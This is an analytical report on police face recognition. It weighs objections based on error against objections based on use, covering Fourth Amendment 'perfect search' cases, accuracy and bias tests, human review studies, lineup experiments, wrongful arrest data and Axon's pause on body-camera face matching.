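The evidence for these objections varies in strength. 404 Media reported, based on internal DHS documents, that people cannot refuse a scan. EPIC raised the possibility that the app would be used on people exercising their right to free speech, but did not establish that this had happened. The objection about warrants comes from a court case. Truthout's *Newly released footage highlights ICE's use of facial recognition technology* describes footage in which agents in Oregon detained farm workers and then held a phone to one man's face. An agent later said that Mobile Fortify "couldn't find him". The agents had no warrant, and in February 2026 a judge ruled the arrests unlawful, which they would have been even with a better app.

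The location data matter more as more officers get the app. In a privacy document from September 2025, ICE described an app for local police working under its authority that would compare faces with more than 250 million government records and attach a location to each photograph. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reported that this app is believed to be Mobile Fortify and more than 1,000 local agencies could get it. By June 2026, some local police had access to an ICE face recognition app (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*).

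Several opponents make arguments that would still apply if the software improved. Democratic members of Congress wrote to ICE in September 2025 that scanning on demand threatens privacy and free speech even when it is accurate. Illinois and Chicago, which sued in January 2026, argue that the app goes far beyond the biometric data collection that Congress has allowed. Dnews nevertheless describes resistance to the app as based on doubts about whether it works.

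### Whether error still matters

The perfect-system test sorts objections well, but it doesn't show that errors are unimportant. A critic can object both to a system's errors and to its use, and either ground is sufficient by itself. The woman in Oregon can object to the wrong names whatever she thinks of immigration enforcement, and someone who thinks no officer should scan strangers can object even if the names are right. Every real system also makes mistakes, so a critic who stops discussing errors abandons the people they harm.

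The test can also mislead because perfect accuracy increases the benefits. An error-free system would find more murderers and missing children and clear more innocent suspects. Stark quotes Hartzog and Selinger as saying that categorical bans are worth considering when the ratio of harm to benefit becomes too unbalanced. Perfect accuracy improves that ratio, unless wider use adds enough harm to cancel the gain. An objection can therefore pass the test and still be outweighed by the benefits.

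Greater accuracy can weaken even an objection based on rights. The Conversation's article describes a right to control one's own biometric data, but allows a good enough cause to override it. Possible benefits count only in proportion to their likelihood, which a more accurate system raises. Accuracy makes no difference only to people who would refuse the system whatever it achieved, and Da Hora comes close to this position. Most other critics would have to argue that the harms from wider use grow faster than the benefits, which depends on how police behave.

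### Wrongful arrests as an argument

Campaigners have a practical reason to keep talking about errors. A wrongful arrest is easier to take to court because it has a named victim and an injury that a court can recognise, whereas American law currently gives little help to someone who objects only to being identified in public. Selinger and Hartzog explain that the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, has historically not covered what people willingly show in public. They see signs of change, particularly the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*, where the majority held that people keep some of this protection in public places.

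The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, combines the two arguments. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) restates the group's position that face recognition is too dangerous for police "whether it is fully accurate or not". But he leads with a *Washington Post* investigation, which found that officers routinely broke their own rules by arresting the software's top match without investigating first. Better software would lead to fewer innocent people being arrested this way, but it would not make officers investigate.

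Robert Williams makes both arguments. Selinger and Hartzog quote him as saying that, even if the technology became accurate, he would not want his daughters' faces in a government database, or police coming to their door because a camera had recorded them at a protest. That view probably got a wider hearing because police had wrongly arrested him.

This makes the warning about strategy too simple. Whether arguing from error concedes the case depends on what advocates ask for. If they cite a wrongful arrest to demand more accurate software, the vendor can eventually supply it, but a rule that police must get a warrant, or never arrest anyone on a match alone, can outlast the errors that prompted it. The Tenth Amendment Center is still right that people who have mostly heard about errors may see no reason to keep such a rule once errors are rare.

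### Denying that AI is capable

The journalist Casey Newton made the strategic argument about AI as a whole in a 2024 essay on AI scepticism. He distinguished critics who think AI is fake from critics who think it is real and dangerous, and argued that the first group offers false comfort because people who believe that AI does not work will not prepare for systems that do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom Newton treated as a leading member of the first group, replied that Newton had misrepresented him and that he had long warned about the dangers of AI as well as its failures.

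Marcus's reply answers the division well, because a system can be unreliable and dangerous at the same time, as Mobile Fortify seems to be. But Newton's argument still works against critics whose only premise is that AI cannot do something. Someone who dismisses the risk of AI-assisted hacking because models write bad code has no argument left when models write good code, but an objection to the power of AI companies does not depend on how well models code.

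The same organisation may make both kinds of argument. In 2025 the AI Now Institute wrote that AI systems often fail at basic tasks. In *San Francisco banned facial recognition tech. Here's why other cities should too* (2019), it had asked whether face recognition would stop harming society if somebody fixed every technical problem and removed all the bias, and answered "Not necessarily". The institute could withdraw its 2025 claim without giving up that answer.

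The perfect-system test has its own drawback when critics apply it to AI in general. Some products, such as software for reading criminality from faces, have no perfect version to imagine. A critic who supposes for the sake of argument that such software works grants the seller's claim, which comes close to criti-hype. Da Hora applies her argument to predictive policing, where software turns records of reported crime into risk scores for neighbourhoods. Residents get more patrols because of a score they cannot contest. A critic of that software can demand proof that the scores predict crime, and also argue that residents should be able to challenge the patrols even if the scores do predict it.

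## The case that accuracy and safeguards answer the objections

Defenders of police face recognition argue that critics compare it with an ideal instead of the real alternative, a detective relying on witnesses, informants and hunches. They say its worst faults were those of early systems, and that simple rules can control the remaining ones. Some also draw on an older idea in American law, that a search that reveals only guilt does not invade an innocent person's privacy.

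### Bias as a technical fault

Stewart Baker, a lawyer who has held senior posts at the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, accepts in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (2022) that the software used to work worse for some groups. He cites a 2012 study in which the best commercial systems matched white people's faces about 94.5% of the time, women's 89.5% and Black people's 88.7%. He blames two technical problems. Developers had fewer minority faces to train on, which would explain why East Asian algorithms outperformed Western ones on Asian faces. Poor lighting and exposure also produced worse pictures of people with darker skin.

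Better data and better cameras should narrow the gap, and Baker finds evidence of this at the border. When CBP checked travellers' faces against their identity photos, its error rate for women fell from 1.7% in a 2017 pilot to 0.2% in 2019, below the rate for men. CBP doesn't record race, but it found that citizenship, a rough proxy, had a negligible effect. Baker compares the remaining differences to a drug that works less well in women, where doctors may change the dose without anyone calling the drug sexist. He thinks the charge of racism helped drive IBM, Microsoft and Amazon out of the market and left it mainly to Chinese and Russian companies.

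Baker's figures mostly concern misses, however. He argues that a system that has trouble recognising Black people will fail to find them, which gives no reason to expect more false arrests. That is correct about misses, but a wrongful arrest starts with a false positive, and NIST still finds large gaps between groups in false positive rates. Baker also assumes that the software reports only matches above a high confidence threshold, often 95%, although many police searches have used no threshold.

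Newer figures from the Security Industry Association put leading face recognition algorithms above 99.7% accuracy, compared with 94.6% to 99.5% for leading fingerprint algorithms and 97.4% to 99.8% for iris scanners. This comparison is a fair reply to anyone who rejects face matching for its error rate but accepts fingerprint matching, though most of the face results come from one-to-one checks on fairly good pictures.

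The association adds that the top 100 algorithms are at least 97.2% accurate even for the worst-performing of 50 demographic groups, women aged 65 to 99 from West Africa. It does not say whether the other 2.8% are misses or false matches. Software that missed 2.8% of these women would still be very good at finding them. But if the errors are false matches, a search for one of these women could wrongly match about 28 of every 1,000 others in the gallery, and the result would be of little use to police.

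### Less room for police discretion

Police often begin with a suspect and then look for evidence. In *Facial Recognition as a Less Bad Option*, the law professor Jane Bambauer argues that face recognition improves on this because the search begins with a picture from the crime, so officers cannot choose whose name comes back. If the software names somebody rich or politically connected, they will find that lead harder to ignore than one from an informant. Officers also learn little beyond a name from the search, whereas following a suspect for a week reveals a good deal about lawful parts of that person's life.

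She also asks critics to compare errors. Witnesses at police lineups make mistakes at least 20% of the time, and she puts the false match rate of face recognition below 1% in ideal conditions and below 10% in the field. These rates are not quite comparable, because a lineup contains a handful of people and a gallery may contain millions. But she is right that a ban on face recognition would leave police relying more on witnesses.

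She argues more broadly that, other things being equal, a society that wants less crime, less punishment or less surveillance has to accept more of at least one of the others. She estimates that an American who commits a violent crime has about a 20% chance of facing prosecution, and a thief or burglar about 7%. Those the police catch serve long sentences. Punching someone in the nose would lead to about three years in prison in the United States and probably less than six months in France or Britain. Researchers have found that the chance of getting caught deters crime more reliably than the length of the sentence, so she wants reformers to accept more detection in exchange for much milder punishment.

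Bambauer limits her claim about discretion to searches that start from a crime or an arrest warrant, and says that mass surveillance and searches that start from a suspect lack these benefits. Mobile Fortify falls outside her defence because the officer chooses whom to scan. Even in a search that starts from a crime, police decide which pictures to run, and she asks whether they would apply the same standard to rioters at a Black Lives Matter protest and at a pro-Trump rally. She expects cheap software to help, because a department that can search every picture has no excuse for searching only some.

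Discretion can also return at the end of a search. *Closed Universe Searches*, an article in the *California Law Review*, gives the example of software that identifies fifteen persons of interest from a surveillance video. If one person committed the crime, the other fourteen are innocent, and a detective still has to decide whom to investigate first.

### The perfect search

The legal idea behind much of this comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Place* (1983). Federal agents had seized a traveller's suitcases at a New York airport and had a trained dog sniff them. The dog reacted to one, and after getting a warrant the agents found more than a kilogram of cocaine inside. The Court said that the sniff was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, because it did not require opening the bag and disclosed only whether it held illegal drugs. The justices said they knew of no other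 investigative method so limited.

The Court still threw out the conviction, because the agents had held the luggage for 90 minutes before the dog sniffed it. Justice William Brennan objected that the Court did not need to rule on the sniff. In a 1984 case he asked his colleagues to imagine a device that could instantly detect cocaine on anyone it was pointed at. By their reasoning, he wrote, police could drive through a neighbourhood and check every house. Bambauer returns to Brennan's warning in a later article, *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024).

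The Court extended the idea to cars in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). A state trooper had stopped Roy Caballes for driving 71 miles per hour in a 65 zone. While the trooper wrote a warning, a colleague walked a drug dog around the car, and it alerted at the boot, which held marijuana. Caballes was sentenced to 12 years in prison. Six justices upheld the sniff, reasoning that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband, so a method that reveals only contraband invades no legitimate privacy. They distinguished an earlier case about a thermal camera aimed at a house, because the camera could also reveal lawful activity, such as someone taking a bath.

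Justice David Souter wrote in dissent that the "infallible dog" is "a creature of legal fiction." He cited a dog with a 71% accuracy rate, another that a court had accepted although it gave false positives between 7% and 38% of the time, and artificial tests in which dogs gave false positives 12.5% to 60% of the time. When a dog is wrong, officers still open the boot and see whatever private things are in it. Later evidence supports him. Reason's *Four-Legged Warrants* reports that the *Chicago Tribune* checked records of suburban traffic stops from 2007 to 2009 and found that police discovered drugs or drug equipment in only 44% of the cars to which dogs alerted. Some of the other alerts may have been reactions to traces of drugs no longer in the car.

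A dog that never made mistakes would answer much of Souter's objection, but not the one in Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's separate dissent, which Souter joined. She warned that police could now, without suspecting anybody, lead dogs along rows of parked cars or around cars waiting at a red light. She added that the Court had never exempted a police method from the Fourth Amendment because it was good at catching the guilty.

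In *Cyberspace, general searches, and digital contraband* (1996), Michael Adler imagined a program that scans hundreds of millions of files across the internet and reports only those that are illegal to possess, such as videos of child sexual abuse. He called this error-free search "perfect". In the past, any rule that kept police away from innocent people's secrets also kept them away from some evidence of crime, so nobody had to decide which of these the Fourth Amendment was for. A perfect search would find the evidence without exposing the secrets, so the question has to be answered. Adler suggested that the old rules had also given people some privacy in which they could resist the state, and that this was worth protecting too.

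### Whether the idea carries over to faces

The perfect-search defence depends on what a correct alert reveals. A drug dog's correct alert reveals cocaine, which is a crime to possess, while a correct face match reveals that a particular person is on a particular street, which is not in itself a crime. By the reasoning in *Caballes*, a face search looks more like the thermal camera than the dog, because it can reveal lawful activity. The comparison with the dog therefore does not explain why courts should allow face searches, though American courts may still do so because they have given little protection to what people show in public.

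| Search | What a correct alert reveals | Could the person be innocent? | What the search examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dog | Drugs in a bag or car | Rarely, for example if somebody else put them there | Every bag or car it passes |
| Scan for illegal files | A file that is illegal to possess | Rarely | Every file |
| Live scan for people with arrest warrants | A wanted person's identity and location | Yes, but there are already legal grounds for arrest | Every passing face |
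| Live scan against a list that police choose | The identity and location of anyone on the list | Yes | Every passing face |
| Search with a crime-scene picture | The name of the person pictured | Yes, if the picture shows a witness or bystander | Every face in the gallery |

Live scanning for people with arrest warrants is the use most like the dog sniff. A person with a valid warrant has no right to avoid arrest, so a correct alert reveals only what police are entitled to know. The argument weakens as police add other people to the list. An entry may be based on a conviction or, as at Rite Aid, on an employee's suspicion, and the software matches faces equally well in either case.

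The other difficulty is that face recognition has to examine everyone to find a few people. So does a dog sniffing a row of cars, but face recognition can examine far more people. It is unsettled whether the law should count all of them as searched. The law professor Orin Kerr wrote in *Revised Version of "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) that courts had recently divided over how much of a search occurs when the government scans a huge database.

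Critics disagree about where the harm lies. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson argues that digital rummaging is a harm in itself, which can make an overbroad government demand for data unconstitutional (Ferguson, 2024). *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment*, a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, illustrates a harm that comes after the scan. An algorithm flags somebody who has bought fertiliser and a truck and emailed an address in Lebanon. The scan discloses very little, but an agent then reads the person's bank, shopping and phone records and learns a great deal about an innocent man, a farmer who wanted advice from his uncle.

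### Deletion, narrow lists and human review

Defenders can answer many of these objections through design. A live system can compare a passer-by's template with the watchlist and, if there is no match, delete it immediately, before any officer sees it. Police then learn nothing about that person, much as they learn nothing from a dog that walks past a suitcase without reacting. This seems a good answer to the worry that police will build a record of where everyone goes, but a weaker one to people who object to the government having the capacity at all, because whoever controls the system can change the deletion setting.

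Bambauer thinks the courts would stop indefinite tracking. She cites the Supreme Court's *Carpenter* decision and a Fourth Amendment ruling that ended a Baltimore police programme, which had kept aerial footage of the whole city for up to six months. She thinks the danger comes more from the cameras and the stored footage than from face matching. She is partly right, but stored footage is much less useful for tracking someone if an officer has to watch it all, and face recognition would make years of it searchable by name.

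Narrow watchlists help reduce harm from both error and misuse. Bambauer suggests that a system at a stadium could alert only for people with outstanding warrants for serious crimes, and that lawmakers or courts could require this. A short list usually produces fewer false alerts. It is also less likely to include protesters or people whose only offence is an unpaid fine. The rule would have to survive pressure to lengthen the list, and that pressure will probably increase if the system works well.

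Human review is a more limited safeguard. Baker thinks that requiring the investigating officer to check a match by eye would probably remove most of the risk of false arrest. But in a large gallery, the software may return the innocent person who looks most like the suspect, which makes the check difficult. How well officers do this in practice is an empirical question. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only harm from error. If police are looking for a woman because she went to a protest, for example, a careful officer will correctly confirm her identity, and the review will not protect her.

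### Accuracy and wider use

Defenders of face recognition often confuse the claim that better accuracy removes harm from errors with the claim that it justifies wider use. Baker shows that some errors have become rarer, then treats the laws restricting face recognition as the result of a moral panic. This may be a fair response to a ban adopted only because of bias, but it does not answer the objection to police being able to identify people in a crowd, which Baker does not discuss.

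The Security Industry Association is more careful, asking for "bounded, appropriate" uses, though it also says that better performance is driving widespread adoption. This supports the idea that improvement widens use, although a trade body has an interest in saying so. The association reports that CBP has compared the faces of more than a billion travellers, caught more than 2,800 people using false identities, and identified over 600,000 people who had overstayed their visas. Supporters of strict immigration enforcement will count identifying the overstays as a benefit, while opponents may count it as a harm. Greater accuracy would not settle that disagreement, because both sides can agree that the software identified the right people.

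Bambauer (2024) describes an ideal "filtered dragnet", a search that reveals nothing to police until there is a high probability that a person committed the crime, and then only the relevant details. She admits that most current methods fall short of this. She thinks the ideal version would protect privacy better than ordinary detective work, and that banning such tools outright would be irresponsible. But she also thinks they endanger society "precisely because they detect crime too well". American law makes a great many things criminal, punishes them harshly, and lets police and prosecutors choose whom to pursue. Low detection rates currently soften the effect of these laws. If police could detect nearly every offence, almost anyone could face prison, and officials would decide whom to spare.

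She proposes that courts accept these searches, provided that police use them evenhandedly and the state arrests and imprisons people only for conduct serious enough to deserve it. She says the searches and the reforms must be adopted together, and calls her proposal "almost embarrassingly" ambitious. The wider searches will probably come first, because a police department can buy better software within a year, while her reforms would need the Supreme Court to rethink much of criminal law.

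## Whether wrong matches fade as accuracy rises

Face recognition software makes far fewer mistakes on benchmarks than it did ten years ago, but this does not show that its mistakes harm fewer people. Police search with worse pictures than most tests use, they search more often than they used to, and officers and witnesses decide what to do with the results. The evidence suggests that error rates are now very low where police use recent software with a strict threshold, but nobody knows whether fewer people are being wrongly arrested.

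### British tests and British practice

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, has tested several face recognition products for the police. One of them, made by the Japanese company NEC and used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, is covered in National Physical Laboratory (2023). Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at a threshold of 0.6, on a scale where 1 is the highest similarity. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, NPL's Tony Mansfield told MPs that the software becomes biased against Black people at low thresholds, although he believed police did not use thresholds that low.

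Software from Idemia did even better in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025). The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people in a gallery of about 180,000 photographs, and the right person came first every time. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the software also raised no false alarms, so the test showed no difference between groups.

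This perfect score probably overstates how well the software will do in use. The 401 people in the test pictures were actors, extras and police cadets, and the photographers retook any shot that was out of focus. The laboratory measured false alarms using only its 684 police-style portraits. Even if each portrait were an independent test, no false alarms in 684 searches could not rule out a true rate as high as about 1 in 230. The gallery was also small. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, says that the Police National Database, which forces across the UK search for suspects, holds over 16.5 million facial records. That is roughly 90 times as many as the test gallery held.

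NPL compared Asian, Black and white people, and defined its Asian category mostly by Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi background. Its results therefore provide little evidence about East Asian women, for whom NIST found some of the highest false alarm rates.

Differences between groups reappeared when NPL moved the threshold out of the safe range. At a low setting, 5% of searches gave false alarms overall, but the rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for people aged 42 or over. At a very high setting, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. NPL notes that worse pictures may require a different threshold, so a police force that uses street camera footage cannot assume the safe range still applies.

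A police force also cannot rely on a threshold tested on another product. Essex Police, which paused its live scanning, had said it would use a threshold of 0.6 or above to treat groups equally. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from NPL's test of NEC's software, while Essex used a Corsight product that NPL evaluated separately, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

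A product from Cognitec is the one British police were actually using to search the national database when the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, gives the false alarm rates at a lower threshold setting:

| Group | Searches that produced a false alarm |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4% |
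| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec, which sells the software, says the later versions are more accurate and much less biased. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

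Police forces had also successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew was biased, complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Investigators want leads, and a stricter system gives them fewer. Better technology therefore reduces errors only if police choose to use it for that purpose.

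Oversight was also weak. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says the regulator was disappointed not to have been told about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. DIGIT reported that police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". In 2026, police in England arrested Alvi Choudhury after face recognition wrongly identified him.

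### Checking a match by eye

Police forces say that people check the software's suggestions before anyone acts on them. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test adds that everyone who uses the national database receives training. This check removes some errors, but it is harder than it sounds.

In 2015, White, Dunn and colleagues, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people a passport photograph and the list of similar faces that commercial software had returned. Untrained students got more than half of the lists wrong, and passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day did no better. Specialist examiners chose correctly about 70% of the time. The paper suggested halving a benchmark score to estimate the accuracy of the software and its user together. That rule is out of date because the software predates modern neural networks, but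 the human limits still apply.

Improvements in software can make the human task harder. Eden Clothier and co-authors (2024) compared the candidate lists that older and newer algorithms produce. The newer algorithms were more accurate, but the strangers on their lists looked more like the person in the picture. Examiners using these lists picked the right person less often when that person was listed, and were less likely to reject the whole list when that person was absent.

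Stricter thresholds have a similar effect. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its settings*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. For each of four commercial algorithms, they found pairs of different people whom the algorithm would wrongly match, and sorted the pairs into three bands by how strict a threshold they would pass. Then 801 untrained reviewers each judged 12 pairs, nine showing different people and three showing the same person.

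Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest, where the errors were hardest to catch. They also rejected, or were unsure of, a third of the true matches. In the strictest band, the reviewers' error rate varied nearly twofold between algorithms that were about equally accurate without human review.

A strict threshold is still worth having. False matches are about 100 times rarer in the strictest band than in the loosest. Reviewers miss about two and a half times as large a share of them, so about 40 times fewer errors should get past both the software and the reviewer. But false matches rise roughly in proportion to the size of the gallery, so a force that used the strictest band to search 40 times as many faces would end up with about as many errors as it would have had with the loosest.

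These numbers are rough. Edakoth and her co-authors used the most similar pairs in each band, which understates the reviewers' average accuracy. But the reviewers saw good photographs and did not know that software had declared a match, whereas an officer usually knows. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, showed people a simulated system's decision alongside each pair of faces. Participants often failed to correct its errors and overruled many of its correct decisions, so people using the system did worse than the system alone.

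### Look-alikes in photo lineups

In the United States, police often put a suspect found by a search into a photo lineup. A witness sees the suspect's picture among five "fillers", pictures of people police know to be innocent, and says whether any of them is the culprit. Police know that a witness who picks a filler is mistaken, but if the witness picks the suspect, they may make an arrest, even though the suspect is in the lineup only because software rated the face as similar to the culprit's.

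Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested whether this becomes more dangerous as police search larger galleries. Using a collection of real mugshots, they treated each of eight men as the culprit and used face recognition to find the most similar picture of somebody else in each of three galleries, which held 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. The fillers were less similar faces, ranked 21st to 25th in the 5,000-image gallery, and stayed the same whichever suspect picture the lineup contained.

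The witnesses were 104 people recruited at the University of Notre Dame. Each studied a picture of the culprit and then sorted eight photographs by whether they showed him, repeating this until they got it right. After a minute's break, they saw six pictures one at a time and said whether each was the man they had studied. They did this for six culprits, which gave 622 usable lineups.

| Picture in the suspect's place | Chose that picture | Chose a filler | Chose nobody | Average confidence after choosing someone (1 to 10) |
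|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Look-alike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Look-alike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
| Look-alike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

With the smallest gallery, the innocent look-alike attracted about 8% of witnesses' choices and each filler about 6% on average, so being the suspect was only slightly worse than being a filler. With the largest gallery, the look-alike's share rose to about 20%, while each filler's rose only to about 8%. The lineup was no longer a fair test of the witness's memory, because the software had already selected one face for its resemblance to the culprit.

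Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Confidence was significantly higher with the largest gallery than with 5,000 images, but not significantly higher than with 500. The averages also combine people who chose the look-alike with people who chose a filler, so they do not measure confidence in the first, more dangerous mistake.

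The main result has limits too. All the pictures were mugshots of Black men, which kept the galleries comparable but leaves open whether other groups would show the same effect. The largest gallery was used with only six of the eight culprits, so the 20.2% depends on six look-alike faces, and one or two unusually close resemblances could have produced much of the increase. There was almost no change between 500 and 5,000 images. The students had just spent a few minutes memorising a face, unlike a victim who saw a robber briefly and views a lineup weeks later, though it isn't obvious who would make more mistakes.

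The proposed explanation is still convincing. Other researchers have found that as a gallery grows, the highest score given to a wrong person rises, while true matches score about the same. Police galleries hold millions of faces, so the most similar stranger in one will often look more like the culprit than any face in this experiment did. Fingerprint databases can produce the same kind of coincidence, which led the FBI to wrongly link the Oregon lawyer Brandon Mayfield to the 2004 Madrid bombings.

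A more accurate algorithm helps a great deal when the culprit is in the gallery, because it ranks his face first. When he is not, a search with no minimum similarity score still returns someone, and a better algorithm may return a stranger who looks more like him. False matches to look-alikes can therefore persist even as benchmark scores improve.

### Known wrongful arrests

Robert Williams's case combined these problems. Michigan State Police searched about 49 million images with a picture from a Detroit shop's security camera. The software returned 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the one ranked ninth, an old driving licence photograph of Williams. That photograph then went into a photo lineup, where a witness picked him. A strict threshold might have returned nobody, but a list of 243 candidates gave the examiner many chances to find a resemblance.

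Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Under the settlement, its police may not arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone, and may not hold a photo lineup based on a result without independent evidence linking the person to the crime. Since 2026, Indiana law has similarly required police who identify a suspect with face recognition to have other evidence supporting a belief that the suspect committed the crime before they conduct a lineup.

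The Indiana rule also fits the American Psychological Association's guidelines on eyewitnesses, which recommend that police have evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup. Argueta and colleagues name nine people whom American police wrongly arrested after a witness picked them from a lineup that followed a face search. They think a law like Indiana's might have prevented many of the known cases.

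One of the nine is Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. A search had returned an old booking photo of her. Police then put an old driving licence photo of her in the lineup, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked her. The victim had not described the culprit as pregnant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. A better algorithm might not have returned her photo, but an officer could also have ruled her out by comparing her with the description.

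The ACLU has counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States. Ten had happened by the end of 2024, across eight states, including two each in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most of the people arrested were not white. The Federation of American Scientists argues that growing use will increasingly affect everyone, and cites a white grandmother from Tennessee whom police wrongly jailed for nearly six months.

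A dozen or so cases over several years are few compared with the number of searches, but the count includes only cases that reached a court or a journalist. Someone held overnight and released may never learn that software had suggested their name, and an innocent person who pleads guilty will not appear in the count.

### More faces, fewer errors per face

Live scanning in London provides the best field evidence that errors have become rare. According to the Metropolitan Police's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025, its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. That is about one false alert per 315,000 faces, or one in 208 alerts. At that rate, scanning ten times as many people would have produced only about 100 false alerts in a year.

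Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the figure has to be compared with the share of Black people among those scanned, which depends on where police park their vans. But even if 40% of those scanned had been Black, far above Black people's share of London's population, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 80 times. The gap between groups has probably not disappeared, though it affects few people.

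The same figures include 2,067 correct alerts and 10 wrong ones, so whether scanning did harm depends mostly on whom police put on the watchlist and what they did after finding them. POST reports that 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live face recognition as of March 2026.

London's record does not apply to retrospective searches. Officers who receive a false live alert can usually check the person's identity on the spot. After a retrospective search, an investigator may have only a poor picture and a name, and may arrest the person at home weeks later. The known wrongful arrests in the United States followed retrospective searches. Police publish nothing for these searches comparable to the Metropolitan Police's count of false alerts.

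### Measuring harm per search

If the error rate falls while use rises, the number of wrongful arrests could rise, fall or stay the same. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Their method estimates the amount of harm and the number of opportunities for harm, which they call exposure, in each of two periods. Dividing harm by exposure distinguishes a system that has become more dangerous from one that people only use more.

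The method can give useful answers where the data are good. American regulators recorded 537 reportable crashes involving self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The researchers estimate that the miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

For face recognition, they asked how many people state and local police wrongly arrest each year on the basis of a face recognition lead. They set out to compare 2024 with 2025, but the harm figures they report are for 2022 and 2024. The AI Incident Database yielded six cases for 2022. For 2024 it yielded six matching reports, which described between 15 and 71 arrests. The ACLU's list has two documented cases in each year. The database therefore suggests that harm at least doubled, while the ACLU's list suggests no change. Both are minimum counts that depend on what journalists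 and lawyers notice.

Exposure was no easier to estimate. The latest usable survey found that 54 of 268 American cities, or 20%, used face recognition in 2020. The researchers extended the trend and estimated 24% for 2022 and 27% for 2024, with a plausible range of 20% to 41% for 2024. The share of cities is a poor substitute for the number of searches, because a city whose police search once a month counts the same as one whose police search a hundred times a day. Police searches on one commercial service reportedly doubled within a year, an increase that the share of cities would not show.

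By the ACLU's count, wrongful arrests per city using the technology fell slightly between 2022 and 2024. By the database's count, they rose to between two and ten times the earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues called the trend "unclassifiable", which seems right. The data don't support citing the growing list of wrongful arrests as evidence that the software is getting worse, or the benchmark scores as evidence that wrongful arrests are disappearing.

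A disclosure requirement could help show whether wrong matches fade as accuracy rises. At a minimum, each police force would need to publish how many searches it ran, which software, threshold and gallery it used, how many searches produced a lead, and how many leads ended in an arrest. It would also report how many of those arrests it dropped because it had the wrong person, how long it held each person wrongly arrested, and their race, sex and age. Those figures would show whether the error rate was falling fast enough to offset growing use. To judge whether face recognition had made policing fairer overall, researchers would also need the rate of wrongful arrests in similar cases where detectives relied on witnesses or informants instead.

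Even full records would miss some innocent people, because police do not always discover their mistakes. Independent testers could reduce this problem by adding trial searches to a force's normal work, using street camera pictures of volunteers who are not in the gallery. Every name the software returned would be wrong, so the testers could count those names, count how many the reviewers passed on, and see how both numbers changed when the force bought a new algorithm or enlarged its gallery.

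## What became of face recognition limits based on unreliability

If rules justified by unreliability lose force as a technology improves, limits on face recognition that rested on error should have loosened as the software got better, and sooner than limits that rested on other grounds. Companies and governments did drop several limits that rested at least partly on error. But the clearest example of one citing better accuracy as a reason is Axon, a maker of police body cameras. Police and lawmakers have also found ways around limits that had little to do with error.

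### Axon's body cameras

Axon, formerly called Taser, is the dominant supplier of body cameras to American police. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said in 2018 that face recognition was not accurate enough for officers to act on, Biometric Update reported, though he also acknowledged concerns about privacy and policy. That year Axon set up an outside ethics board, which concluded in June 2019 that the technology was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras (Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board, 2019).

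The board's minimum requirements were far greater accuracy and equal performance across groups, and it planned to discuss, once Axon had met them, whether such cameras could ever be justified. It also wanted evidence of benefits, limits on how far police could customise the product, and an open democratic decision in any place that adopted it.

Axon agreed not to go ahead, but Smith's statement was narrower than the board's conclusions. He said the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to Complex. The company kept working on the technology in the laboratory.

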